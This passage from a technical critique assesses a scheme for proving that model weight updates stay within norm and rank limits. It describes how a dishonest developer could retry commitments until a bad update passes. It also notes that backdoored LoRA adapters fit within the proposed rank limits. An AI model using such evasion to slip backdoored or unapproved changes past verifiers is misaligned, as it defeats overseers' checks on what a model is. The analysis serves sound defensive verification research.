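Even the two misses in 500 could matter. The prototype generates its random challenges by hashing the proof's own messages, so that no verifier has to take part. If the projections are generated the same way, a dishonest developer could keep making new commitments until a bad update passed, which would take about 250 attempts at this rate. To prevent this, the verifier should choose the projections after receiving the commitments, or the chance of a miss should be small enough to make retrying impractical.

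The verifier must also state which norm the limit refers to. Suppose ΔW is ε times the identity matrix of width 4,096. Its spectral norm is ε, but its Frobenius norm is √4,096 × ε = 64ε, and a typical random projection is also around 64ε. A threshold of a few times ε would therefore reject this change almost every time, even though its spectral norm is within a limit of ε. Shang and Chen state their limits in the Frobenius norm, which the projections measure.

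### What a bounded change can still do

Shang and Chen say that their method "constrains how parameters change, not how the model behaves", and that an attacker within the limits may still cause undesirable behaviour. They argue that the limits make attacks harder, because a backdoor usually needs large or coordinated changes. The LoRA experiments cast some doubt on this, since a policy that allowed rank 16 would accept the rank of the backdoored adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained.

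The recommended limits are also generous. Shang and Chen suggest setting the norm limit at two to three times the norm of legitimate updates, and allowing twice the expected rank when the verifier doesn't know the training method. A valid proof covers only the committed model and doesn't show that the developer's servers run it.

### Why a hash can be shorter

Shang and Chen also state a lower bound on the length of a proof that at most a fixed share of a model's *n* weights changed. According to their theorem, if nothing else restricts the change, the proof must grow in proportion to *n* to hold against a developer with unlimited computing power.

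A 32-byte hash doesn't contradict this, because it proves only that two files are equal, not how many weights differ. It also relies on the attacker having limited computing power.

The argument for the lower bound has a gap, however. It assumes that distinguishing at most *t* altered weights from at least 3*t* requires a message whose length is proportional to *n*, even if some errors are acceptable. Random sampling can need far less communication. If either at most 10 per cent or at least 30 per cent of the weights have changed, the verifier can compare 100 randomly chosen weights and check whether more than 20 differ. This gives the wrong answer less than 2 per cent of the time, however large the model is. The result that Shang and Chen cite concerns a much harder problem, in which the two cases are only about √*n* weights apart. Their theorem may hold in some form, but this argument doesn't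 prove it.
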